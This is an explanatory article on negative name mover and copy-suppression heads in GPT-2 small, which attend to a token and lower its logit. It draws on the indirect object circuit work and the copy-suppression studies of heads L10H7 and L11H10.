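# Negative name mover and copy-suppression heads: when attention to a token lowers its probability

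## Why an attention weight cannot show the direction of a head's effect

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Many heads copy a word by attending to it and making the model more likely to produce it next. Negative name mover heads and copy-suppression heads attend to a word in much the same way but make the model less likely to produce it, so anyone who looks only at where these heads attend will mistake suppression for copying.

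Take the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Suppose that at the final word two heads each place 80 per cent of their attention on "Mary". One of them raises the score of "Mary" as the next word and the other lowers it. A diagram of their attention would show the same thick line running back to the same name, twice. Heads that lower the name really exist. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two of them in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 heads in each layer, while working out how it completes sentences like this one. The two are L10H7 and L11H10, meaning head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, with layers and heads both counted from zero. (Some papers write 10.7 and 11.10.)

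### How a head's output reaches a word's score

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token and its position. In each layer, the attention heads add to this vector, and then so does an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Nothing overwrites the stream, so a later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding the opposite.

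After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, to turn the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit of "Mary" is the dot product of that vector with u_Mary, the unembedding vector for "Mary". A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a head that added 3 to every logit would leave them unchanged.

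An attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at each position up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a raw attention score. A softmax over positions turns these scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head also computes a value vector v_j from the stream at each position j. It sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, then multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

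Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these steps separate into two parts. The query and key weights matter only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights likewise matter only through their product, the OV circuit (W_OV = W_O W_V), which determines what the head writes about the tokens it attends to. The choice of which tokens to read from is "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes it.

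If we reverse the sign of every number in a head's output matrix, the head's attention pattern on a given text stays the same, because the model computes the pattern before it applies the output matrix. But everything the head writes now points in the opposite direction. So for any head that raises the logit of "Mary", there is a possible head with an identical attention pattern that lowers it by the same amount.

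### The contribution of one position to one logit

A short formula gives the amount that a head adds directly to the logit of a token y by attending to position j:

contribution = α_j × (u_y · W_O v_j)

Here α_j is the attention weight on position j. The bracket, called the write, measures how far the head's output from that position points along the unembedding vector of y. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads with this quantity. In their example, two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in a passage when the correct answer to the question is "Yuki". One head has an attention weight of 0.30 but writes at right angles to the "Yuki" direction, so it contributes roughly zero. The other has a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. The example shows that the attention weight alone doesn't determine the size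 of a head's effect, and it doesn't determine the sign either.

The attention weight is the softmax of the raw scores s:

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_n), with the sum running over all the positions the head can see

The exponential of any real number is positive, so the weight always lies between 0 and 1. A raw score of −50 gives a tiny positive weight. A head therefore cannot attend "against" a word, and a low weight means that the word contributes little to the head's output. The write can be positive or negative because the unembedding vectors and the value and output matrices contain both positive and negative numbers, so when the product of the weight and the write is negative, its sign comes from the write.

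*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, a 2022 paper on explaining text classifiers, notes that attention matrices contain only positive numbers, although people often want importance scores with a sign. It considers leaving out the softmax so that negative values can appear. That would not show whether a head raises or lowers a token's probability. A negative raw score means that a query and a key match poorly, but when a head suppresses "Mary", its query matches the key for "Mary" very well.

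Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, call non-negative attention weights a weak constraint in an ordinary transformer, because a head can still subtract through its signed value and output projections. They also describe designs to which the argument from non-negative weights does not apply. Differential attention computes its weights as the difference of two softmax maps, and Cog Attention gives each weight the sign of the query-key product. In such a model, either the weight or the write could make a contribution negative, and a negative weight on a negative write would raise the logit. GPT-2 uses the ordinary softmax, so the argument holds for all its heads.

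A signed measure also needs the right reference direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, split a position's share in an attention layer's output into the attention weight, the relative length of the vector it supplies, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the layer's whole output. Only the cosine can be negative. Its sign shows whether the position reinforces or opposes the rest of the layer, not whether it raises the logit of "Mary". If the layer as a whole lowers that logit, a position that opposes the layer may well raise it.

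GPT-2 applies layer normalisation just before the unembedding, so a bare dot product with the unembedding vector is not correctly scaled, as Wang and colleagues note. The sign of the dot product is more reliable than its size because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, one can fold everything in the normalisation into the neighbouring weights except division by a single positive number. That division scales all contributions at that position by the same factor.

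### An invented example

As a made-up example with only two candidate names, suppose the rest of the model gives "Mary" a logit of 2.0 and "John" a logit of 1.0. Head A puts an attention weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and would add 3.0 to the "Mary" logit per unit of attention, so it contributes 0.8 × 3.0 = +2.4. Head B puts the same weight on "Mary" but would subtract 2.0 per unit of attention, so it contributes 0.8 × −2.0 = −1.6. Neither head changes the "John" logit.

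| Heads present | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| A without B | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| B without A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

With both heads in place, the model still predicts "Mary", but with a lower probability than it would without B. It is easy to miss that a head lowers a word's probability when the model predicts the word anyway.

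With A held fixed, the probability of "Mary" falls as B attends more to the name, from 0.97 at a weight of 0 to 0.93 at 0.4, 0.86 at 0.8, and 0.80 at the maximum of 1. The attention weight therefore scales B's effect, but a reader also has to know the sign of what B writes to tell whether that effect raises or lowers the probability.

The table holds everything else fixed when a head is removed, but in a real model, removing one head can change how another behaves. If B is in a later layer than A and its query depends on A's output, removing A also changes how much B attends to "Mary", so the third row would be different.

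### Copying, with a plus or a minus sign

The example assumed writes of +3.0 and −2.0. In a real head, these values come from the weights, and Elhage and colleagues showed how to calculate them. They multiply the OV circuit by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other, which gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion entries in all. Each entry is the effect on one token's logit when the head attends fully to a given token. The diagonal entries give the effect of attending to a token on that same token's logit. A positive diagonal entry means that the head copies the token, and a negative one means that it lowers the token's logit.

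The table has billions of entries, too many to inspect, so "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" summarises it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is, roughly, a set of tokens whose logits the head changes in proportion to how much it attends to that set, and the eigenvalue is the constant of proportionality. A positive eigenvalue means that the tokens in the set raise one another's logits. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a small one-layer model were copying heads. The paper acknowledges that the measure is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them.

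That count of 10 in 12 probably explains why attention to a word looks like a sign that the head raises the word's probability. In a model like that, this guess would usually be right. It is wrong for the minority of heads that lower the word's probability, and the attention pattern doesn't show which heads those are.

The 2021 paper also noted that some heads in larger models had strongly negative eigenvalues, and suggested that they delete information from the residual stream to free up room for later layers. Those heads attended mainly to the current token, so any deletion would happen at their own position. A negative name mover head does something more specific. It attends to a name several words earlier and makes that name less likely to be predicted as the next word.

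In a one-layer model, the value vector at "Mary" depends on little besides the token itself, so a given head always changes the "Mary" logit by about the same amount per unit of attention. By layer 10 of a deeper model, the residual stream at that position also contains whatever the ten earlier layers have added, so what the head writes can change with the sentence. A head's learned weights show its general tendency, but its effect in a particular sentence has to be measured in that sentence.

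### The attended token and the task score

Researchers call a head "negative" in two senses, and a head can fit one without the other. In the first sense, the head lowers the logit of the token it attends to. In the second, it lowers the task score by reducing the model's preference for the answer the experimenters count as correct. In the indirect object task, the usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the name mentioned once (here "Mary", the correct answer) minus the logit of the repeated name ("John").

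In the invented example, head B is negative by both standards because it lowers the logit of "Mary" and cuts the logit difference from 3.4 to 1.8. If B had instead attended to "John" and lowered its logit by 1.6, it would still be reducing the logit of the name it attended to, but the logit difference would rise by 1.6. Conversely, a head that raises the logits of the names it attends to would reduce the logit difference whenever it attended to "John".

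Whether B seems to help or hurt depends just as much on which answer is correct. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual next token. If "Mary" comes next, B raises the loss by 0.12, from 0.03 to 0.15. If "John" comes next, B lowers it by 1.48, from 3.43 to 1.95. With these numbers, B lowers the average loss as long as "Mary" is correct in fewer than about 92 per cent of such cases, but a test set in which "Mary" is always correct would make B look like a defect.

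*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines a negative head as one that primarily reduces the model's confidence in particular completions, whether or not this improves predictions. Its opening example for the head L10H7 is "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict a second "love". L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war" and so reduces the loss.

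### Four ways to measure what a head does

A head's direct logit contribution is the formula above, summed over all the positions the head attends to. In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) divides a head's effect on the logits into two parts. One is the head's output multiplied by the unembedding, and the other comes through later layers, which read that output and change their own. The direct contribution covers only the first part. It can be positive or negative, and computing it takes no more than one run of the model. Gema and colleagues caution that the direct path is a better approximation near the end of a network. It should suit the heads discussed here, because only one MLP follows L11H10, and McDougall and colleagues found that most of L10H7's effect on the loss ran along the direct path.

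Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of texts, and the choice of set determines what information the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, so the replacement kept the information that the head writes a name but not which name. They had also tried setting outputs to zero, which gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. If ablating head B raises the logit of "Mary", B was lowering it. Unless the experimenter blocks them, later components can react to the ablation, so the total change in the logit may understate or distort the head's own effect.

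Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, keeps such reactions out. They run the model on the original sentence and on a version with different names, and store the activations from both. Then they run the original again, replacing the output of the head under study with its output from the altered sentence and freezing every other head at its original output. The MLPs and normalisations recompute as usual. The resulting change in the logits can pass through MLPs but not through other heads, so the "direct effect" in a path-patching experiment is slightly broader than a direct logit contribution, and the two numbers may differ. The altered names remove the head's information about "Mary", so if patching raises the logit difference, the head had been reducing the model's preference for the correct answer.

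The logit lens, introduced by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applies the final unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model had stopped there. This gives a provisional ranking of next tokens, which in GPT-2 tends to move gradually towards the final one. The lens does not single out any head, and nostalgebraist warns that it shows only part of what the stream contains. It is useful for studying suppression when applied just before a head acts, because a head can suppress a prediction only if earlier layers have already made it.

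## Indirect objects: two heads that attend to the right name and lower it

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its opening clause introduces two names, the main clause repeats one of them, and the sentence should end with the other. Wang and colleagues call the repeated name S, for subject, and the other name IO, for indirect object. S1 and S2 are the two mentions of the subject. END is the last word of the prompt, here "to", where the model makes its prediction.

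The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Some templates don't involve a gift, such as the one that produces sentences like "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to". Every name, place and object is a single token, so the words line up from one sentence to the next. Each template has two versions, with the indirect object before or after the subject in the opening clause, so a model cannot succeed by always picking the earlier name.

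Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored IO above S 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The average probability of IO was 49 per cent, because other words can also follow "to". For one such sentence in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that repeats part of the analysis, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70 per cent, "the" 4.7 per cent and "John" 4.5 per cent. The logit difference compares only the two names.

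The model fails in some cases that the average doesn't show. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) describes a test on all nine million sentences that one version of the templates can produce. The model failed on a noticeable share of the names, including "Lisa".

The comparison sentences use three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", so no name is repeated and no single answer is right. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, the team's companion post, explains this choice. In an earlier version, the team removed a head by replacing its output with its average over ordinary task sentences. That average retained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one, so removing the heads that detect repetition seemed to have little effect.

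### The circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads that performs most of the task. It finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. Three duplicate token heads and four induction heads detect at S2 that "John" has occurred before. The induction heads rely on two previous token heads, which copy information about each word to the position after it. Four S-inhibition heads then pass the information that "John" is repeated to END and make later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Eight backup name movers contribute little unless the name movers are knocked out. The remaining two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, are the negative name mover heads.

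These 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when the model's other heads were mean-ablated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the measurement on 200 new prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They got a logit difference of 3.48 for the model and 3.12 for the circuit, or 90 per cent.

### Patching one head at a time

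Wang and colleagues started at the output, looking for heads that change the logits directly. They path patched each of the 144 heads in turn. At the END position, they replaced the head's output with the one it had produced for the three-name sentence, held the other heads fixed, and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Patching L9H9 replaces the "Mary" it was writing into the residual stream with something about Anna, Peter or Tom, which has little bearing on the choice between "Mary" and "John". The other heads cannot adjust, so the model loses L9H9's support for "Mary" and the logit difference falls. Patching L9H6 or L10H0 also lowered the logit difference. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it, meaning the model favored the right answer more strongly once either head had lost its information about the names.

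That result does not yet show that the two heads lower "Mary", because the logit difference would also rise if a head had been raising "John" and then stopped. Some heads in the same circuit do raise "John". For example, L11H2, one of the backup heads, attends more to the first "John" than to "Mary" and writes mostly in the direction of "John". Distinguishing the two possibilities requires checking which name a head attends to and what it writes about that name.

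The TransformerLens notebook finds the same split using direct logit contributions on only eight prompts. L9H6 and L9H9 contribute strongly to the right answer, and L10H7 and L11H10 contribute strongly against it. According to the notebook, L10H7 alone makes the wrong name seven times more likely relative to the right one. That is a change of about 1.9 in the logit difference, more than half the final value of 3.55 on those prompts. The logit lens results are consistent with this, as the model shows no ability to do the task before layer 7, gains nearly all of its preference for IO in the attention heads of layer 9, and then loses some of it in layers 10 and 11.

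### What the attention patterns have in common

The name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO. Wang and colleagues give no separate average for the negative heads, but they report that these heads share all of the name movers' properties except the direction of what they write. In the TransformerLens notebook, the strongest heads of both kinds attend to the indirect object, and the accompanying comment is that this suggests they are "simply copying the name attended to". That is a reasonable reading of the attention patterns, but earlier measurements in the notebook show that two of the heads, L10H7 and L11H10, push the model away from that name.

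Wang and colleagues plotted each head's attention to a name against its effect on that name's logit. The horizontal axis is the head's attention from END to the name, summed over both mentions for "John". The vertical axis is the dot product of the head's output with the name's unembedding vector, so a point above zero means the head raises the name's logit. For the name movers, the correlation over 500 samples was above 0.81. The more L9H9 attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit, whether the name is "Mary" or "John".

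For a negative head, the points should slope downwards, with more attention accompanying a more negative output. Wang and colleagues do not give a correlation for these heads. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) drew the same kind of plot for L11H10 in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They describe the negative heads as lowering IO and writing in the opposite direction to the name movers. As in the invented example, the amount of attention affects how strongly a head changes the name's score, but does not determine whether the score rises or falls.

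The vertical axis of this plot uses the head's whole output, which mixes contributions from every position it attends to, so the suppression of "Mary" could in principle come from another word. *VISIT* (2023), which introduces a tool for drawing the flow of information through a model, rules this out for one head and one sentence. On the Mary-and-John prompt, "Mary" has a low probability when the tool projects a negative head's output onto the vocabulary, and it ranks near the top for a name mover. The layer 10 negative head takes this content from the value vector at "Mary", so the suppression comes from the word the head attends to.

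### The copy score and its negative

The copy score measures what a head would write if it attended only to a name, regardless of where it actually attends. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at the name's position just after the first MLP, when it still holds little besides the name. They multiplied this vector by the head's OV matrix, which simulates an attention weight of 1 on that position, then applied the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three name movers scored above 95 per cent, while an average head scored below 20 per cent.

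For the negative heads, *Interpretability in the Wild* repeated the calculation with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. This roughly reverses the ranking, so the top five tokens are now the ones that the real head lowers most. The negative heads reached 98 per cent on this negative copy score, against 12 per cent for an average head. So when L10H7 or L11H10 attends fully to a name, that name is nearly always among the five tokens in the whole vocabulary that the head lowers most. A head that merely failed to copy would do badly on both the original score and the negative one.

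| | Name movers | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Logit difference after path patching | Falls | Rises |
| Main target of attention at END | IO, with an average weight of 0.59 | IO |
| Effect of more attention to a name | Raises its logit more (correlation above 0.81) | Lowers its logit more |
| Share of names copied, by the matching score | Above 95% (copy score) | 98% (negative copy score) |

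The score counts how often a name lands in the top or bottom five but ignores how much its logit changes. It also gives a layer 10 head a vector from the bottom of the network, whereas in a real run nine more layers would have added to that position by then. These limits would worry me more if the evidence from weights and behaviour conflicted, but the patching, the direct contributions and the copy scores all divide the heads the same way. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reaches the same division with another weight-based method, classing all three name movers as copying names and both negative heads as the suppressing variant of the same operation.

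### Lowering a name's logit and reducing attention to it

The four S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) work differently from negative name movers, but the two types are easy to confuse. At END, S-inhibition heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" and make "John" a less likely answer, as a negative name mover would if it attended to that name.

Wang and colleagues found the four S-inhibition heads by patching each head's output into the queries of the name movers and letting the name movers respond, rather than patching its direct path to the logits. Patching any of the four this way lowered the logit difference. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". So an S-inhibition head adds something to the residual stream at END that makes the name movers' queries match "John" less well.

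The S-inhibition signal is mostly about position. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes its main part as "Don't attend to the name in first/second position", depending on where the subject stands in the opening clause. A smaller part identifies the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two by feeding in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. With both parts intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Replacing the name information with that of a random name reduced it to 2.45, and reversing the position information reduced it to −0.99. With both reversed, it was −3.16, almost the negative of the original, because the name movers now attended to "John" and copied that name instead. Their weights were unchanged, and they still raised the logit of whichever name they attended to.

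In the earlier formula, a head's contribution is its attention weight times its write. An S-inhibition head changes the name movers' attention weights, while a negative name mover subtracts from the logit through its own write. Since attention weights cannot go below zero, steering a name mover away from "John" can at most reduce that head's contribution to "John" to zero. L10H7, a negative name mover, can push a name's logit below what it would have been with no name mover at all.

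S-inhibition heads improve the task score by keeping the wrong name from being copied, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small reduce it by lowering the right name. A negative head can also improve the score if it attends to the wrong name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes one such head in the larger GPT-2 medium, L19H1, which attends to the subject and lowers it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, report heads in fully trained Pythia models, another family of language models, that also help by lowering the repeated name. Like L10H7, these heads lower the name they attend to.

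### How much the two heads cost

Wang and colleagues also removed the negative heads from the circuit while the circuit ran on its own. The logit difference was 3.13 without L11H10 and 3.27 without L10H7. With both heads removed it was 4.07, above the complete model's 3.56. Removing the second head therefore adds 0.94 if L11H10 is removed first and 0.8 if L10H7 is removed first.

A search for the parts of a model that perform a task can easily miss heads like these. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out the negative heads, the backup heads and a few others, and its logit difference still came within 0.1 of the full model's. The omissions became visible only when the researchers knocked out further heads in both the circuit and the model, at random or a whole class at a time, and compared the results.

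### The hedging guess

Wang and colleagues speculated that training might produce two heads that work against the right answer because they help the model "hedge", so that it avoids a very high loss when it is mistaken.

Repeating the arithmetic of the invented example with more realistic numbers shows how this could help the model. Counting only the two names, suppose the negative heads reduce the logit difference from 4.56 to 3.56, about the size of the effect in the circuit. When IO is the true next word, the loss rises by 0.02, from 0.01 to 0.03. When S is the true next word, the loss falls by 0.98, from 4.57 to 3.59. The two heads would therefore reduce the average loss if the less favoured name were right in more than about 2 per cent of such cases, which seems quite possible in ordinary text. The researchers constructed every sentence in the task to make IO correct, so their experiments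 could not test this guess.

Hedging alone doesn't explain why training would strengthen three heads that raise a name's probability and then add two more that lower it. If a model were too confident about names, its name movers could simply write less strongly.

Chhabra and colleagues produced relevant evidence while studying fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 small further on 6,360 sentences from the task. If the negative heads only protected against mistakes, one might expect this training to weaken them, because IO is always correct and the protection is never needed. The logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and to 26.83 after a hundred, but the negative heads' direct contribution against IO also grew. Chhabra and colleagues take this as a hint that the heads matter to the task in some way the score does not capture. Another possible explanation is that the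 negative heads respond to how strongly earlier layers predict a name. If so, stronger name movers would make them write more, even if their own weights had hardly changed.

Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on sentences in which the subject replaced the final name, so that it learned to write "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes the logit difference had gone from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now raised S and lowered IO. The negative heads switched as well, and L11H10 now lowered S. It thus opposed whichever name the name movers promoted, rather than always lowering IO. The training changed the weights of the whole model, so this result cannot show how the switch came about, but it suggests that the two kinds of head are linked.

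### What the 2022 work left open

Wang and colleagues traced what controls the name movers' queries but did not do the same for the negative heads. They therefore showed that L10H7 and L11H10 attend to IO, but not how they come to do so. They noticed that the negative heads' output depends on name movers in earlier layers, and that knocking out the name movers weakened the negative heads' effect. They said both the reason and the mechanism were unclear.

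The explanation of the rest of the circuit also has gaps. The researchers could not fully explain where the S-inhibition heads attend, and they left the MLPs largely unexamined, although the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first are knocked out. The logit difference also varies from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of about 40 per cent, and the companion post has no good explanation for this. In a comment below the post, one of the team describes a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that this should make no difference. About half of the original logit difference remained after these replacements.

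Nainani and colleagues found a problem with the three-step outline. They added "Mary was happy" to the prompt between the trip to the store and the gift of the drink. Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that discards repeated names has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89 per cent of the time, with a logit difference of 2.12. The circuit alone does better than the whole model, at 2.72. This is an artifact of mean ablation, which cuts the repetition-detecting heads off from every name except the second "John", so the circuit always steers away from "John".

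These gaps mostly concern how the model works out which name to prefer. The negative heads are at the other end of the circuit, where one can measure what a head writes without knowing how the earlier layers chose the name. The evidence about them would therefore still hold if the outline of the circuit were substantially revised, but it covers only first names in 15 kinds of sentence. McDougall and colleagues later found that the name movers entirely control the negative heads' behaviour in this task, and that L10H7 has much the same effect on words of all kinds in ordinary text.

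## Ordinary text: how L10H7 finds a predicted word and suppresses it

In the indirect object task, L10H7 lowers the logits of first names in a small set of sentence templates. McDougall and colleagues studied the same head on ordinary web text from OpenWebText, an open-source imitation of GPT-2's training data, and found that it does this to words of nearly every kind. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. The researchers call this copy suppression. Their 2023 preprint and the version published in November 2024 give the same main figures.

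### Three steps in one phrase

In the phrase "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 small predicts the next word at the position of "and". Components before layer 10 copy the earlier "love", adding a prediction of "love" to the residual stream at that position. L10H7 computes its query from this stream, and the query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there. It then writes a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers the logit of "love". Without L10H7, the model completes the phrase with a second "love".

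None of these steps involves "war", and the head helps it only because the softmax divides a fixed total of probability among all the tokens. As an invented example, suppose that just before L10H7 acts, "love" has a logit of 3, "war" has a logit of 2, and the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 10. "Love" then has a probability of 0.54 and "war" has 0.20. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the probability of "love" drops to 0.14 and that of "war" rises to 0.37, although the logit of "war" hasn't changed. The loss on "war" falls from 1.62 to 1.00. The probability of every token except "love" rises by the same factor of about 1.86, so the head would have helped whichever of them came next.

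The examples from web text follow the same pattern. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict another "Adobe". L10H7 attends to the first "Adobe" and lowers that prediction, and the next word is "passwords". Another passage mentions a "tourist area in Beijing" and continues with "A university in". The earlier layers predict "Beijing" again, L10H7 lowers that prediction, and the next word is "Northeastern". After "successfully stopped cocaine and", the head lowers the prediction of a second "cocaine", and the next word is "alcohol".

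In all three examples, L10H7 attends back to the word that the model was about to repeat, as a copying head would.

### A test on the predictions that matter most to the head

Hand-picked examples cannot show how common this is. The researchers therefore mean-ablated L10H7 and looked for the predictions on which the loss rose. They sampled from the 5 per cent with the greatest effect, which accounted for half of all the loss that the head saves. A sampled prediction counted as copy suppression if one earlier token in the text, the source token, met three conditions:

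1. Just before L10H7, the logit lens placed the token among the ten most likely next tokens.
2. The token was one of the two in the text to which L10H7 attended most.
3. The token was among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

McDougall and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the sampled predictions passed. A token picked at random from the vocabulary would meet the last condition only about once in 5,000 tries.

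The choice of sample makes the first condition easier to meet. Lowering the logit of a token that already has almost no probability barely changes the loss, so if the head works by suppression, it will mostly have lowered a strong prediction in the cases with a large effect. But the choice of sample did not guarantee that the strong prediction would be a word from earlier in the text, or that the head would be attending to it. A head that reduced the loss by raising the correct word's logit would have failed the test.

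The sample also contains only cases in which the head helped. Elsewhere in their data, the researchers found that L10H7 raised the loss almost as often as it lowered it. One would expect this of a head that lowers the probability of repeated words without information about what comes next.

### Most of the effect goes straight to the output

To separate L10H7's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components, the researchers ablated the direct and indirect paths separately. Ablating the direct path raised the model's average loss of about 3.03 by 0.0102, which means the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token fell by about 1 per cent. Ablating the indirect paths raised the loss by only 0.0016.

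About half of the indirect effect ran through L11H10, the other negative head, which also performs copy suppression one layer later. Normally, L10H7 has already reduced the prediction of the repeated word in the residual stream that L11H10 receives, so there is less left to suppress. If L10H7's output reaches the logits but not L11H10, L11H10 responds to the full prediction and lowers it again, so the two heads together suppress the word too much. When the researchers left the path to L11H10 intact and cut the other indirect paths, the loss rose by 0.0008 instead of 0.0016.

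L10H7 affects the model's output mainly through the direct path, by what it writes to the logits itself, so the head's weights are worth studying on their own.

### What L10H7 writes about a word

The researchers computed a version of the table that Elhage and colleagues had proposed, in which a head's OV circuit sits between the embedding and the unembedding:

W_U × W_OV × MLP0(W_E)

W_U contains the unembedding vectors, W_E the embedding vectors, and MLP0 is the MLP in the first layer. The columns stand for attended tokens and the rows for the tokens whose logits change, so the diagonal again holds the head's effect on the attended token's own logit.

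Elhage and colleagues used the plain embedding where this table has MLP0's output. The replacement matters because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. With a shared matrix, a model with no layers would have to give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order. Earlier studies of GPT-2 small also found that MLP0's output often matters more than the embedding for later parts of a circuit that depend on a token's identity.

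McDougall and colleagues call this substitute the effective embedding. They obtain it by passing a token's embedding through MLP0 with attention switched off, so that it depends only on that token. To test whether later layers rely on the original embedding, they ran the model on 3,000 documents and subtracted that embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0 had added its output. The loss should have risen if later layers relied on it, but it fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

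If L10H7 suppresses the tokens it attends to, the diagonal entry should be among the most negative in its column. It is one of the ten most negative entries out of 50,257 for 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5 per cent of the column for 98.86 per cent. The second figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lowest 5 per cent of a column contains about 2,500 tokens. The top-ten figure is better evidence that the head suppresses the attended word specifically, rather than a large group of words that includes it.

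The table describes an artificial case where L10H7 attends to one position containing information about one token. In real text, the nine layers after the first have also added to that position by the time L10H7 reads it. To check whether this changes the result, the researchers took every pair of positions in a sample of OpenWebText where L10H7's attention weight exceeded 10 per cent. For each pair, they calculated the direct effect of what the head moved from the source token. The source was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24 per cent of cases, a little below the figure from the weights.

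The researchers selected the pairs by attention alone, so readers can use this figure to interpret an attention diagram. When L10H7 gives a word more than 10 per cent of its attention, that word is, about four times in five, among the ten tokens that the head lowers most through that connection. A copying head that gave the word the same attention would usually raise it.

### Function words and related forms

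Many of the tokens that L10H7 fails to suppress are function words. The least suppressed include "of", "that", "their", "the", "in", "to" and "a", as well as "nevertheless" and the marker that separates documents. A random sample of the 3,724 tokens that L10H7 failed to suppress by a looser standard than the top ten included words such as "plainly", "utterly", "entire" and "Before", but few nouns.

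Function words have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token in GPT-2 small. A logit is a dot product with the token's unembedding vector, so the same write changes a function word's logit by less, even if it points in exactly the right direction. That may be part of the reason "of" ranks so low in its own column. There is also less to suppress, since "the" is likely in almost any passage and having seen it once gives little reason to predict it again. Either way, L10H7's attention to a function word is much weaker evidence that the head is lowering that word's logit.

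The head also suppresses words that it did not attend to if they are closely related to one that it did. In 42 per cent of the pairs from web text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. McDougall and colleagues noticed that the most suppressed token in these cases was often another form of the same word. They wrote rules that count two tokens as related if they differ only in capitalisation, in a leading space or in being singular or plural, if they share a root, or if one is a fragment of the other. Under these rules, the most suppressed token was related to the source in 90 per cent of these cases.

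| Token L10H7 attends to | Prediction it lowers | What came next | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prisons" | "prison" | a hyphen | Plural and singular |
| "VR", without a leading space | "VR", with a leading space | "reality" | Leading space |
| "keley" | "Berkeley" | "California" | Fragment of the same name |
| "Wrap" | "wrapping" | "sealing" | Verb form and capital letter |

The leading space matters because GPT-2 tokenizes a word differently with and without a space before it. Without the space, "Berkeley" splits into "Ber" and "keley". An attention diagram would then show L10H7 attending to the fragment "keley", while the token whose probability it lowers is the full name.

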